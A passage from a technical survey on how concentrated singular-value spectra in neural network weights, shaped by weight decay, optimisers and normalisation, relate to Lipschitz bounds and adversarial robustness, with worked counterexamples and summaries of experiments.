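Both bounds concern Euclidean length. For attacks with an ℓ∞ budget, the relevant gain is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Barsbey and colleagues prove a companion upper bound for this gain that uses the concentration of the row sums instead of the singular values. That bound also falls if each row has only a few large weights. Ordinary sparsity, where individual weights are near zero, could therefore help against ℓ∞ attacks, but the singular-value bound predicts no such benefit for ℓ2 attacks.

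For an h × h matrix, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ gains can differ by a factor of up to √h. For example, the 1,024 × 1,024 identity matrix has an ℓ∞ gain of 1. A matrix of the same size with perpendicular rows and entries of ±1/32 has the same singular values, all equal to 1, but an ℓ∞ gain of 32.

In practice the two gains may still move together. Barsbey and colleagues adjusted the entries of random matrices to increase one gain while holding the Frobenius norm fixed, and the other gain rose as well. Maximising the ℓ∞ gain put all the weight into one row, while maximising the spectral norm produced a matrix of rank one. A matrix with a single non-zero row also has rank one, so in both cases the spectral norm equalled the Frobenius norm. These are extreme cases of concentration, which trained weights need not approach.

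### Interlayer alignment

The usual upper bound on a network's gain is the product of its layers' spectral norms. The gain reaches this bound only if each layer's dominant output direction is also the next layer's dominant input direction and ReLU leaves that direction unchanged.

Suppose a network has two layers with nothing between them, each with singular values 10 and 1. The joint gain depends on the angle between the output direction that the first layer stretches most and the input direction that the second layer stretches most.

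| Angle between the two directions | Largest joint gain |
|---|---|
| 0° (aligned) | 100 |
| 45° | 71 |
| 80° | 22 |
| 90° (crossed) | 10 |

In the crossed case, the second layer applies its tenfold stretch only to the direction that the first layer left unchanged. Every perturbation therefore grows by a factor of 10, so the network as a whole has no dominant direction, even though each layer has one.

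In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. If two 1,000-wide layers each have one singular value of 10 and 999 of 1, and their dominant directions are random relative to each other, the largest gain through both layers is typically about 12. Training could produce much closer alignment than chance.

ReLU can also partly align perpendicular directions. Suppose the first layer's dominant output direction is (1, 1)/√2 and the second layer's dominant input direction is (1, −1)/√2, with singular values of 10 and 1 in both layers as before. When both hidden units are active, the largest gain is 10. When ReLU switches off the second unit, (1, 1)/√2 becomes (1, 0)/√2, which has a component along (1, −1)/√2, and the largest gain rises to 50.5.

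Barsbey and colleagues therefore multiply the product of layer bounds by a correction for each pair of neighbouring layers:

alignment = max over D of ‖√Σ₂ V₂ᵀ D U₁ √Σ₁‖ / √(σ₁(W₁) σ₁(W₂)) + remainder

Here U₁ holds the k dominant output directions of the earlier layer W₁, V₂ holds the k dominant input directions of the later layer W₂, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ hold the corresponding singular values. The matrix D records which hidden units are active, and the maximum is over all possible activation patterns. The square roots appear because the proof splits each layer's singular values into two equal factors and assigns one to each side of the layer. The remainder accounts for the weaker directions and vanishes as the matrices approach exact rank k. The correction can always be taken to be at most 1.

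For the crossed layers with k = 2, the alignment is 0.32, which reduces the product of norms from 100 to 32, still above the true gain of 10. The correction can't close this gap because half of each layer's stretch lies at an outer end of the network, where there is no neighbouring layer to compare it with. For the layers whose directions ReLU brings together, the corrected bound is 55, close to the true gain of 50.5.

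The full theorem is looser than this because it replaces each spectral norm with the upper bound for a single layer. On the crossed layers it gives 122 with k = 1 and about 1,600 with k = 2, both worse than the uncorrected product of 100. Barsbey and colleagues accept the looseness because the terms of the resulting formula correspond to properties an engineer can change: each layer's compressibility, spread and scale, and its alignment with the next layer.

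With h hidden units there are 2ʰ patterns of active units to search, so Barsbey and colleagues approximate the maximum with a greedy method. Scaman and Virmaux had found this method to be within about 1% of the exact answer on small cases. When Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers at different ranks, the product of spectral norms rose as the weights became more compressible. Alignment showed no consistent trend, so it apparently did not fall to offset the higher norms. When they penalised alignment during training, compressible networks became more robust.

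### From the Lipschitz bound to the loss

The last step converts a limit on gain into a limit on how much an attack can increase the loss. Barsbey and colleagues prove it for two classes and the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the signed score, positive when the prediction is correct. An attacker who changes the input by at most δ can move the final hidden features by at most δL, where L is an upper bound on the gain of the layers before the classifier. If the classifier's weight vector C has length ‖C‖, this changes the score by at most δL‖C‖. The logistic loss never rises faster than its score falls, so

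average loss under attack ≤ average clean loss + δ × L × ‖C‖

The bound depends on the budget, the gain L and the classifier's scale ‖C‖, and the clean loss partly reflects the margin. Suppose the clean loss is 0.1, L = 10 and ‖C‖ = 1. A misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so an average loss below ln 2 means that at least one input is classified correctly. The theorem guarantees this only for budgets below 0.059. On small digit classifiers, the measured increase in loss closely tracks the bound but is about a tenth as large.

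The inequality is an upper bound on gain, so it limits how much harm an attack can do but does not guarantee that an attack will do any. Only experiments can therefore show whether compressible networks are more vulnerable.

### The condition number and relative sensitivity

Savostianova and colleagues approach the question through relative gain. Their theorem states that the largest relative gain of a network, for very small perturbations, is at most

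(product of the condition numbers of the weight matrices) × (product of the condition numbers of the activation functions)

The proof uses the fact that the relative gain of two operations in sequence is the product of their relative gains. This holds because the size of the intermediate result appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. The worst-case relative gain of the sequence therefore can't exceed the product of the two worst-case relative gains, and repeating the argument extends this bound to any number of layers.

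To allow for matrices with zero singular values, Savostianova and colleagues define the condition number with the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only on the directions it does not erase. They then state that the largest relative gain of a linear map equals this condition number. The flat low-rank matrix is already a counterexample, and a two-dimensional one shows that the error has no limit. Let

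W = diag(1, 0) and x = (t, 1)

The pseudo-inverse of W is W itself, so the condition number is 1. The matrix maps x to (t, 0), which has length t. A small perturbation along the first axis keeps its full length, so its relative gain is

√(1 + t²) / t

This is 10 when t = 0.1 and 100 when t = 0.01. It grows without limit as t approaches zero because the matrix removes nearly all of the input but leaves the perturbation intact.

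The proof for sequences of operations is sound, but the pseudo-inverse condition number is not a valid worst-case bound for a single layer with a null space, meaning input directions that the layer maps to zero. Every layer with fewer outputs than inputs has a null space, and so does every low-rank layer. Schotthöfer and colleagues restate the bound and apply it to low-rank layers, where it can fail.

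The result holds again if the bound accounts for how much of the input W erases. If a fraction c of the input's length lies in the directions that W does not erase, the relative gain is at most the condition number divided by c. In the example, c is t/√(1 + t²), and the corrected bound is exact. Low-rank training may therefore be safe if it keeps the directions in which real images have most of their length, but we can't tell from the condition number whether it does.

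Activation functions raise a similar difficulty. Savostianova and colleagues list several with finite condition numbers, including leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. Plain ReLU is not on the list because it can remove almost all of an input. It turns (−1, t) into (0, t), so the relative gain is again unlimited. They calculate the condition number of leaky ReLU one unit at a time and get 1, but for a whole layer measured in Euclidean length, the worst case is 1 divided by the slope. With a slope of 0.01, the input (−1, t) shrinks to about a hundredth of its length as t approaches zero, while a perturbation of its second entry does not shrink at all. The bound still holds for leaky ReLU, but at this slope it includes a factor of 100 per layer.

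Schotthöfer and colleagues add a bound on the condition number itself. They factor each low-rank layer into two matrices with perpendicular unit columns and a small square matrix S, which holds all the non-zero singular values. They then measure how far the squared singular values of S are from being equal, as R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖, where α² is the mean squared singular value. If σᵣ is the smallest singular value of S, then

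condition number ≤ exp(R(S) / (√2 σᵣ²))

For singular values of 1.1 and 1, the bound is 1.11 and the true condition number is 1.10. For singular values of 10 and 1, the bound is about 3 × 10²¹, but the true condition number is 10. The bound is informative only when the singular values are nearly equal, which is the state their training method is meant to produce.

### The rescaling objection

All the results so far use the singular values of each layer's weights, but networks with different singular values can compute the same function. In a ReLU network, one can multiply all the weights entering a hidden unit by a positive number and divide all the weights leaving it by the same number. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by that number, so the two changes cancel and the network gives the same output for every input.

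Start with two layers whose weight matrices W₁ and W₂ are both the 2 × 2 identity. Multiply W₁ on the left by diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ on the right by the inverse, diag(0.1, 10).

| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values of W₁ | 1, 1 | 10, 0.1 |
| Singular values of W₂ | 1, 1 | 10, 0.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 1 | 100 |
| Product of condition numbers | 1 | 10,000 |
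| Largest gain of the network | 1 | 1 |

The rescaled layers look highly concentrated and badly conditioned, yet both networks classify every image identically and fail under the same attacks. The upper bounds are valid for both networks but have very different values, even though the networks compute the same function.

Rescaling can also determine which direction dominates. Multiplying the weights entering any one hidden unit by a large enough number turns the layer's dominant right singular vector towards that unit's weight vector. So if attacks align with a layer's dominant direction, that alignment depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

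Barsbey and colleagues note that arbitrary scaling of the parameters would remove any direct link between compressibility and Lipschitz constants, which is why the Frobenius norm appears in their bounds. Fixing each layer's Frobenius norm rules out making one layer ten times larger and the next ten times smaller, but it doesn't generally fix the relative scales of the units within a layer.

One remedy is to balance the network before measuring it, by choosing each hidden unit's scaling factor so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. Among all rescaled versions of a network, the balanced one has the smallest sum of squared weights. In the example, balancing turns the rescaled network back into the original. It also removes the dominant directions from the crossed pair diag(10, 1) and diag(1, 10). After balancing, all four singular values are √10, about 3.2, and the product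 of the spectral norms is 10, which is the true gain. The aligned pair, with diag(10, 1) in both layers, is already balanced, so it keeps its dominant direction.

Training may do some of this balancing. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, pushes the weights towards the version with the smallest sum of squares. Even without weight decay, gradient descent with very small steps preserves the difference between the squared lengths of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, because the rescaling does not change the loss. That difference therefore stays small if training starts with small weights. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, do not preserve this difference. Spectra from trained networks are therefore unlikely to be as arbitrary as the example, but comparing networks trained in different ways is safer after balancing.

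The Jacobian avoids the difficulty because it describes the network's function, which rescaling does not change. But unlike a weight matrix, it varies with the input. The Jacobians at many different inputs would therefore have to share their dominant directions to support the idea that concentrated weights create a few globally sensitive directions.

### Normalisation and flat spectra

Many networks contain batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each feature according to its values across the batch of examples being processed. Multiplying the preceding weight matrix by 10 then has no effect, because the normalisation divides the factor out, so the matrix's scale has no meaning on its own. Normalisation can also make a network extremely sensitive even when its weight matrices have no dominant directions.

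Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, study networks without ReLU in which each layer multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix and then normalises the result. All the singular values of an orthogonal matrix are 1, so every weight matrix has the lowest possible condition number and the highest possible stable rank. Even so, they prove that for any depth m, some orthogonal weights give the network a Lipschitz constant of at least Ceᵞᵐ, for positive constants C and γ that do not depend on m.

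In this theorem the input is a whole batch, a matrix with one row per example and one column per feature. The normalisation scales each column to length 1. Suppose a batch has two features with nearly identical values, so that its two columns are almost parallel and its singular values are 1.41 and 0.1. An orthogonal matrix can turn these columns into their sum and difference, up to a constant, without stretching anything. The new columns have lengths of 1.41 and 0.1, so normalisation multiplies the sum by 0.71 and the difference by 10.

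The proof compares two batches. The first has a very small smallest singular value, and the second is identical except that this value is zero. At each layer, some rotation lets normalisation make the first batch's singular values more equal by at least a fixed factor, until the smallest is well above zero. The second batch stays rank-deficient because each layer only multiplies it by invertible matrices. The distance between a full-rank matrix and a rank-deficient one is at least the full-rank matrix's smallest singular value, so the outputs are a fixed distance apart even though the inputs were exponentially close.

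Normalisation can produce unlimited sensitivity in a single layer. If a column has length η just before normalisation, reversing its sign moves the input by 2η and the output by 2. The ratio, 1/η, grows without bound as η shrinks. Practical implementations prevent this by adding a small constant to the divisor. Soleymani and colleagues state that their conclusion still holds with this constant, and they extend the construction to ReLU and to normalisation that also subtracts the mean. In the ReLU version, a constant shift keeps every unit active, so ReLU has no effect.

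Soleymani and colleagues also show that the instability can change a decision. A linear classifier placed halfway between the two outputs separates them with a margin that does not shrink with depth, so an exponentially small perturbation flips the label. They chose both the weights and the classifier for this purpose, and the theorem does not show that training would find them. In experiments with two features, they selected each rotation by searching over angles. The ratio of output distance to input distance grew exponentially with depth for the constructed pairs, but its median and 95th percentile stayed nearly flat for random pairs of nearby inputs.

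The result also depends on using the statistics of the current batch. After training, networks usually replace them with stored averages, so batch normalisation becomes a fixed scaling of each feature. One can then merge this scaling into the neighbouring weight matrix, which changes that matrix's singular values. The spectrum before merging may therefore be a poor description of the deployed network.

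Soleymani and colleagues tested a related prediction on images. If normalisation amplifies new singular directions, noise that adds such directions to an image should do more damage than noise of the same size that does not. They treated each image as a matrix of pixel values and compared four kinds of random noise:

- independent noise in every pixel, which raises the rank;
- one random value for each column, repeated down all the rows;
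- one random value for each row, repeated across all the columns;
- changes to the image's singular values alone, which keep its original singular directions.

All four types of noise had the same total energy before the researchers clipped pixel values to the valid range. They tested small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10, all with batch normalisation. Noise confined to the original singular directions generally did the least harm to accuracy, confidence and margins, and it changed fewer predictions.

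The experiments agree only partly with the theorem. The theorem concerns the rank of a batch of examples, while the experiments vary the rank of a single image. Row and column noise has rank one and often left an image's effective rank unchanged or reduced it, yet it did more harm than noise in the original singular directions. The damage therefore did not simply follow the increase in rank. Changing only the singular values may also preserve more of the visual structure that any classifier relies on, with or without normalisation.

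Comparisons with matched networks that lacked batch normalisation partly address that last possibility. On the digit and clothing datasets, networks with batch normalisation often stayed accurate at low noise and then failed more abruptly as the noise grew, while the others tended to decline more gradually. This suggests that normalisation affects how a network fails under random noise, but the comparisons did not test adversarial noise.

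## How concentrated the weights of trained networks are, and why

A network's weights start as random numbers, so the natural comparison for a trained weight matrix is a random matrix of the same size and scale. Even a random matrix has unequal singular values. If a large m × n matrix, with m no larger than n, has independent entries with mean 0 and standard deviation s, nearly all its singular values lie between s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m), by the Marchenko–Pastur law. In a square matrix they run from almost 0 to 2s√n. In a matrix four times as long as it is wide, a common shape in transformers, the largest is only three times the smallest.

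| Measure | Random 1,000 × 1,000 | Random 4,000 × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 250 | 444 |
| Participation ratio | 500 | 800 |
| Entropy effective rank | 805 | 966 |
| Top gain divided by typical gain | 2 | 1.5 |

The earlier power-law matrix with a = 0.5 has almost the same entropy effective rank as a random square matrix, but its stable rank is 7.5, compared with 250 for the random matrix.

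### Measured spectra

Each transformer block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. In the attention layer, the query and key matrices determine how much information each token (a piece of text) receives from the others, and the value and attention-output matrices determine what that information is. The feed-forward layer widens each token's list of numbers with an up-projection and narrows it again with a down-projection. Some models add a gate matrix to this layer.

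Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the matrices of three pretrained language models, BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B, with the Marchenko–Pastur range. They fitted the range to each matrix's own variance, so the comparison holds size and scale fixed. In the tenth block, these matrices had singular values outside the range:

| Matrix | Pythia-410M | Llama 3.1 8B |
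|---|---|---|
| Query | Above | Above |
| Key and value | Above | Above and below |
| Attention output | None | None |
| Up-projection | Above and below | Above and below |
| Gate | No such matrix | Above and below |
| Down-projection | Above and below | None below |

Pythia's value matrices also differed by depth, with many more large singular values in block 20 than in block 2. In all three models, the query matrices departed further from the random range, on average across blocks, than the attention-output matrices did.

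Zhang and colleagues report the effective rank of each layer in their two small transformers, which add numbers modulo 67. They trained one with AdamW, a standard optimiser that combines Adam with weight decay. For the other, they used a sampling method that finds typical weights among all those that solve the task at the same total weight norm.

| Matrix | AdamW | Sampled | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
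| Query | 2.2 | 96.8 | 103 |
| Key | 7.2 | 97.4 | 103 |
| Value | 33.6 | 84.2 | 103 |
| Attention output | 36.2 | 83.5 | 103 |
| Up-projection | 48.1 | 116.1 | 124 |
| Down-projection | 33.7 | 116.6 | 124 |

The figures are entropy effective ranks, with a maximum of 128. The sampled network's weights are nearly as spread out as random numbers, and it still gets every test question right, so the task doesn't require concentrated weights, even though AdamW produced them. The gap between the two networks may be much smaller in other settings, because this model has only one layer, its weight decay of 1.0 is ten times the usual setting for language models, and the AdamW network also had a lower training loss.

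The main evidence for convolutional networks comes from *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* by Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022). They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and measured rank by counting the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest. A random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a rank of about 999 by this measure, so a low rank means that training has nearly eliminated some directions. The average rank fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. In each layer, the singular values split into a group of large values and a group of small ones, and smaller batches made the large values larger and the small ones smaller. VGG-16, an older image network, behaved the same way.

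These ranks are for the matrix whose rows are a convolutional layer's filters. The layer's gains are the singular values of the much larger matrix that applies those filters at every position in the image, and they differ from the singular values of the filter matrix.

### A few outliers and hundreds of useful directions

The weight matrices of large language models can have much higher rank than some theory predicts. Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, prove that long enough training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and weight decay brings the weight matrix of a ReLU network close to rank two. By contrast, the attention-output matrices in the tenth block of Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B have no singular values outside the range expected of a random matrix, so their stable rank is at least about a quarter of their width.

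An older line of work describes trained spectra as heavy-tailed. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Martin and Mahoney applied random matrix theory to image networks. They found that in large, well-trained networks the big singular values thin out gradually, roughly as a power law, instead of stopping at the edge of the range expected of a random matrix. A heavy-tailed spectrum can look low-rank or high-rank depending on the measure, as the power law with a = 0.5 shows. Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore about which part of the spectrum to count.

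To test how many directions a network needs, Staats and colleagues sorted Pythia's singular values into tenths by size, set one tenth to zero in every matrix of a given type, and measured the rise in perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity greatly for every type. In the query, key and value matrices, the effect gradually shrank as the removed singular values got smaller. In the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle.

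Outliers and a useful bulk can coexist in the same matrix. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix could have ten singular values of 20 and 990 distributed between 0 and 2 as in a random matrix. Its stable rank would be 12.5 and its top gain nine times its typical gain, but its entropy effective rank would be about 560. For inputs spread evenly over all directions, the ten outliers would produce 80% of the squared length of the output. Keeping only those ten would leave an error 45% as long as the full output, and in a deep network such errors can compound from layer to layer.

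A weak direction can also matter more to a decision than a strong one. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, study what happens when one truncates the final layer of a classifier. If z is the input to that layer, the lead of one class over another is

lead = σ₁(d·u₁)(v₁·z) + σ₂(d·u₂)(v₂·z) + …

where d has a 1 for the first class, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. A singular value of 20 with alignments d·u = 0.05 and v·z = 0.1 adds 0.1 to the lead. A singular value of 1 with both alignments at 0.5 adds 0.25.

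Learning can also produce very small singular values. Random square matrices have many singular values close to zero, so a small one in a trained square matrix is little evidence of learning. Elongated random matrices have none close to zero, so a singular value far below the random range suggests that training has suppressed that direction. Staats and colleagues found that, in Pythia's up- and down-projections, such directions matched the structure of the layer's inputs mainly late in training.

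Fine-tuning changes which singular directions matter for a model's accuracy. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from BERT, about 77 out of 768 in each matrix, then fine-tuned it to answer yes-or-no questions, its accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs. When they fine-tuned first and then removed the smallest tenth, accuracy fell sharply. They suggest that compressing a model after safety training could undo some of that training, though they did not test this.

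### How gradients and weight decay concentrate the weights

For a single training example, the gradient of a fully connected layer's weights is the outer product of an error vector and the layer's input, so it has rank one. The gradient for a batch of B examples is a sum of B such matrices, so its rank is at most B. If the inputs share a large component and the errors don't cancel, that component dominates the sum, and repeated updates increase the layer's response along it.

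Measurements of Pythia fit this account. Staats and colleagues compared each layer's right singular vectors with the principal directions of its inputs, the perpendicular directions that describe how those inputs vary. They did not match before training, but after 1,000 updates the vectors with large singular values had begun to align with principal directions in every type of matrix. In one BERT up-projection, the overlap later exceeded 0.5, compared with roughly 0.12 expected by chance.

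This alignment affects relative gain, because a dominant direction amplifies the signal as well as the perturbation when ordinary inputs also lie partly along it. But the overlap score takes the best match among all the principal directions, including those along which the inputs barely vary, so it doesn't show how much of a typical input lies along the dominant direction.

Gradient updates alone leave the random starting matrix in place underneath. Weight decay removes it. Galanti and colleagues write the weights after T steps of SGD as

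W(T) = (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ W(T − n) + (the last n updates)

where μ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the weight decay. The first term shrinks exponentially as n grows. The second has rank at most nB in a fully connected layer. In a convolutional layer, one must also multiply by the number of image patches that the filter covers. Once the norm of the weights has settled, the matrix is within a relative error ε of one whose rank is at most

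patches × B × ln(2/ε) / (2μλ)

The proof needs no assumption about the data and covers many architectures, but the bound is very loose. With a batch size of 6, a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.008 and an error of 30%, the bound is about 7,100, which is below the 10,000 width of the network that Galanti and colleagues built to test it. With a more ordinary batch size of 128, a weight decay of 0.0005 and an error of 10%, the bound is 3.8 million. The theorem identifies a mechanism and predicts the direction of each effect, which their experiments confirm, but it can't explain how low the measured ranks are.

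Without weight decay, training may not tend towards low rank. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, study ReLU networks with two hidden units and two training examples. When the angle between the inputs is more than 90° but less than 180° and the targets are linearly independent, a network with a rank-one first layer can fit both examples perfectly. They prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps, starting from small weights, never ends at such a solution. They also tested this in 288 training runs. The loss became negligible in 79 of them, and none of those 79 networks was close to rank one.

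They prove the opposite for deep networks with the smallest possible weights. Suppose a network with k layers, each with a Frobenius norm of at most B, fits the data. Under mild conditions on the data, a deeper network with K layers that fits it with the smallest total norm satisfies

average of (spectral norm / Frobenius norm) ≥ (1/B)^(k/K)

With k = 3 and B = 10, the average ratio is at least 0.32 for 6 layers and 0.79 for 30, which correspond to stable ranks of about 10 and 1.6. The bound rises with depth because the extra layers only have to pass on a single number, and a rank-one matrix can do that with the smallest norm. The theorem requires a single output, an exact fit and the global minimum of the norm, and ordinary training guarantees none of these.

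### Weight decay on factored layers

Weight decay can reduce the rank of attention layers more directly, because their matrices act in pairs. The query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through their product, and the value and output matrices also act as a product. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows that applying weight decay to two factors A and B amounts to penalising the nuclear norm of ABᵀ, the sum of its singular values.

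The case of single numbers shows why. If ab = w, the smallest value of (a² + b²)/2 is |w|, reached when a and b have the same magnitude. The penalty on the product is therefore |w| instead of w², and its slope stays constant as w shrinks, so it can push a weak direction to zero.

For matrices, the equivalent of equal magnitudes is AᵀA = BᵀB. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product. Under gradient descent with very small steps, A changes at the rate −GB − λA and B at the rate −GᵀA − λB. In the rate of change of AᵀA − BᵀB, the terms with G cancel, which leaves

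d/dt (AᵀA − BᵀB) = −2λ(AᵀA − BᵀB)

The difference decays exponentially, so the nuclear norm penalty takes effect long before training ends. The proof assumes a differentiable loss and bounded weights. For AdamW, Kobayashi and colleagues need further simplifying assumptions.

They also solve a small linear case exactly, in which the ideal matrix has singular values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the inputs have no preferred direction, and λ = 0.4.

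| | Ideal matrix | Decay on two factors | Decay on one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.57, 0.43, 0.29, 0.14 |
| Stable rank | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Top gain | 1 | 0.6 | 0.71 |

Weight decay on both factors of a factored matrix subtracts λ from every singular value of their product, while weight decay on a single matrix divides every singular value by 1 + λ. The factored matrix ends up more concentrated but with a smaller largest singular value. A bias toward low rank therefore doesn't imply greater absolute sensitivity, and its effect on the network depends on whether the margins and the weights of other layers also shrink.

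Kobayashi and colleagues tested the prediction on a 125-million-parameter language model and a vision transformer. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. In both networks, the rank of the attention products fell as weight decay rose, and it was noticeably lower at the common setting of 0.1 than with no decay. Some decay on the attention layers improved the language model. With feed-forward decay at 0.25, perplexity was 11.63 without attention decay, 11.52 with attention decay at 0.1, and 11.58 with it at 0.25.

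In the published weights of the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, the paired factors are almost balanced and the norm penalty nearly equals the nuclear norm. This is evidence that the mechanism operates in this model, but a balanced pair could still have a flat spectrum.

When two factors are balanced, their singular values are the square roots of the product's, so the product can be much more concentrated than measurements of a single factor suggest. For example, if the query and key matrices are balanced, a ratio of 100 between two singular values of the query–key product appears as a ratio of 10 in the query matrix.

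Factorisation also limits rank directly. In a transformer with a width of 768 and 12 attention heads, each head's query and key matrices reduce 768 numbers to 64, so their product has at most 64 non-zero singular values even before training. Engineers impose a similar limit when they replace a full matrix with a product UVᵀ, where U and V each have r columns. The r remaining singular values may be equal or very unequal. If training applies weight decay to U and V, the nuclear norm penalty also acts on these values.

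Developers may have reason to use stronger weight decay in future. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models of up to four billion parameters learned reasoning tasks better during fine-tuning when they had been pretrained with a decay of 0.3 to 1.0 instead of the default 0.1. The results of Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that attention layers will become more concentrated if developers adopt such settings.

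### The optimiser

SGD changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so a singular direction of the gradient with 100 times the singular value of another gets an update 100 times as large. Muon, a newer optimiser, makes the updates in all these directions about the same size. It takes a running average of recent gradients and sets all its non-zero singular values to about 1, while keeping its singular directions.

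With weight decay, Muon also limits the spectral norm. Each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, and adds a matrix whose spectral norm is η. The two effects balance at a spectral norm of 1/λ, and any excess decays exponentially. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves this and checks it on several networks. In ResNet-18 with λ = 2, all the singular values fell below 0.5 within about 400 steps and stayed there. But ResNet-18 contains batch normalisation, which cancels the scale of the weights before it, so this limit doesn't by itself restrict the network's gain.

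Chen, Li and Liu compared the query, key and value matrices of a LLaMA model with half a billion parameters, trained once with Muon and once with AdamW. Only the Muon spectra were visibly regularised. They attribute the difference to a nuclear norm constraint, but their theorem constrains the spectral norm, which limits the largest singular value and so prevents extreme outliers without pushing the small singular values to zero.

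Andriianov and colleagues measured the entropy effective rank directly and found that, with the same ordinary weight decay of 0.1, Muon and SOAP (another optimiser that uses the matrix structure of the weights) produced higher effective ranks than the other optimisers, whose final ranks were close together. This is consistent with the idea that equalised updates counteract concentration. These measurements don't show whether flatter spectra also make a network harder to attack.

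Their own method, spectral weight decay, concentrates the weights by subtracting the same amount from every singular value. For example, subtracting 0.05 from singular values of 10 and 0.1 gives 9.95 and 0.05, which raises their ratio from 100 to 199. Ordinary decay multiplies every singular value by the same factor, so the same pair becomes 9.9 and 0.099 and the ratio stays at 100. In a LLaMA-type model with 257 million parameters, spectral decay lowered the mean effective rank by a factor of 2.17 compared with training without decay, while the validation loss rose by 1.10%.

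How much the loss rose as the rank fell depended on the optimiser and on when spectral decay was applied. With Muon, the loss rose steeply. When Andriianov and colleagues applied spectral decay only in a short fine-tuning stage, to a 124-million-parameter model already trained with ordinary decay, reducing the rank by just 15.9% raised the loss by 2.46%. It is evidently easier to train a network to use fewer directions from the start than to remove them later.

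### From a large singular value to a sensitive network

The formula for the final layer also shows why a large singular value in one layer does not establish that the whole network is sensitive. If a perturbation changes the layer's input by a, the lead of one class over another changes by

σ₁(d·u₁)(v₁·a) + σ₂(d·u₂)(v₂·a) + …

Suppose u₁ has the same entry for every class. Then d·u₁ is zero, and a perturbation along v₁ shifts all the scores equally, so no decision changes even if σ₁ is 100.

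A difference in robustness between an AdamW network and a Muon network wouldn't settle the matter either, because the optimiser can also affect the weight norm, the margins and the features the network learns.

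## Experiments that train networks to have more concentrated weights

A training experiment can deliberately change how concentrated the weights are while trying to hold everything else fixed. Two research groups did this by penalising the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that networks trained with the penalty were harder to attack, while Barsbey and colleagues found that they were easier to attack. The most obvious difference between the experiments is that only Barsbey and colleagues held the scale of the weights fixed.

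### A nuclear norm penalty at a fixed scale

Barsbey and colleagues ran their most tightly controlled test on the MNIST handwritten digit images, using a network with one hidden layer of 400 ReLU units and no bias terms. They added α times the nuclear norm of the first weight matrix to the training loss, rescaled that matrix to a fixed Frobenius norm at every step, and compared networks trained with different values of α.

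Without the rescaling, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the first matrix and enlarging the classifier's weights to compensate, which would not concentrate the singular values. At a fixed Frobenius norm, the nuclear norm falls only if the singular values become more unequal. With 400 singular values and a Frobenius norm of 1, the nuclear norm is 20 when they are all equal and 1 when only one is non-zero. The largest singular value is 0.05 in the first case and 1 in the second.

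As α rose, the singular values became more concentrated, and the networks stayed accurate when Barsbey and colleagues removed more of the small singular values. Accuracy under AutoPGD attacks fell steeply. The attacks aligned more with the dominant singular directions, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

Fixing the Frobenius norm is a limited control, however. Rescaling a whole layer of this network multiplies all the scores by the same factor and changes no decision, so robust accuracy can't depend directly on the layer's scale. The classifier's weights were also free to grow or shrink. The fixed norm still matters because it changes which solution training finds and makes the penalty act on the shape of the spectrum.

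In another experiment that illustrates this, they trained fully connected networks with no sparsity penalty and fixed the layers' Frobenius norms at increasingly large values. Robust accuracy fell as the norms grew. A larger norm does not change which decision rules such a network can represent, so training must have produced a more fragile rule. Scale therefore needs to be controlled during training because it affects which rule the network learns, not because large weights are fragile in themselves.

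### Limiting the rank in larger networks

Nuclear norm penalties take a lot of computation in large networks because they require repeated singular value decompositions. For CIFAR-10, Barsbey and colleagues instead replaced each weight matrix with a product of two thinner ones, which limits its rank to a chosen r. They used fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 2,000 units and again fixed the Frobenius norms. Networks with lower ranks had lower robust accuracy.

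Part of such a fall could reflect a worse classifier, since images the network already misclassifies also count as failures under attack. They therefore also divided robust accuracy by clean accuracy, and this ratio fell too. If a weaker network loses mainly the hardest images, the ones it still classifies correctly should be easier to defend, and the ratio should rise. The fall in the ratio therefore suggests that lower clean accuracy does not fully explain the fall in robust accuracy, although it does not show that the remaining images had the same margins as before.

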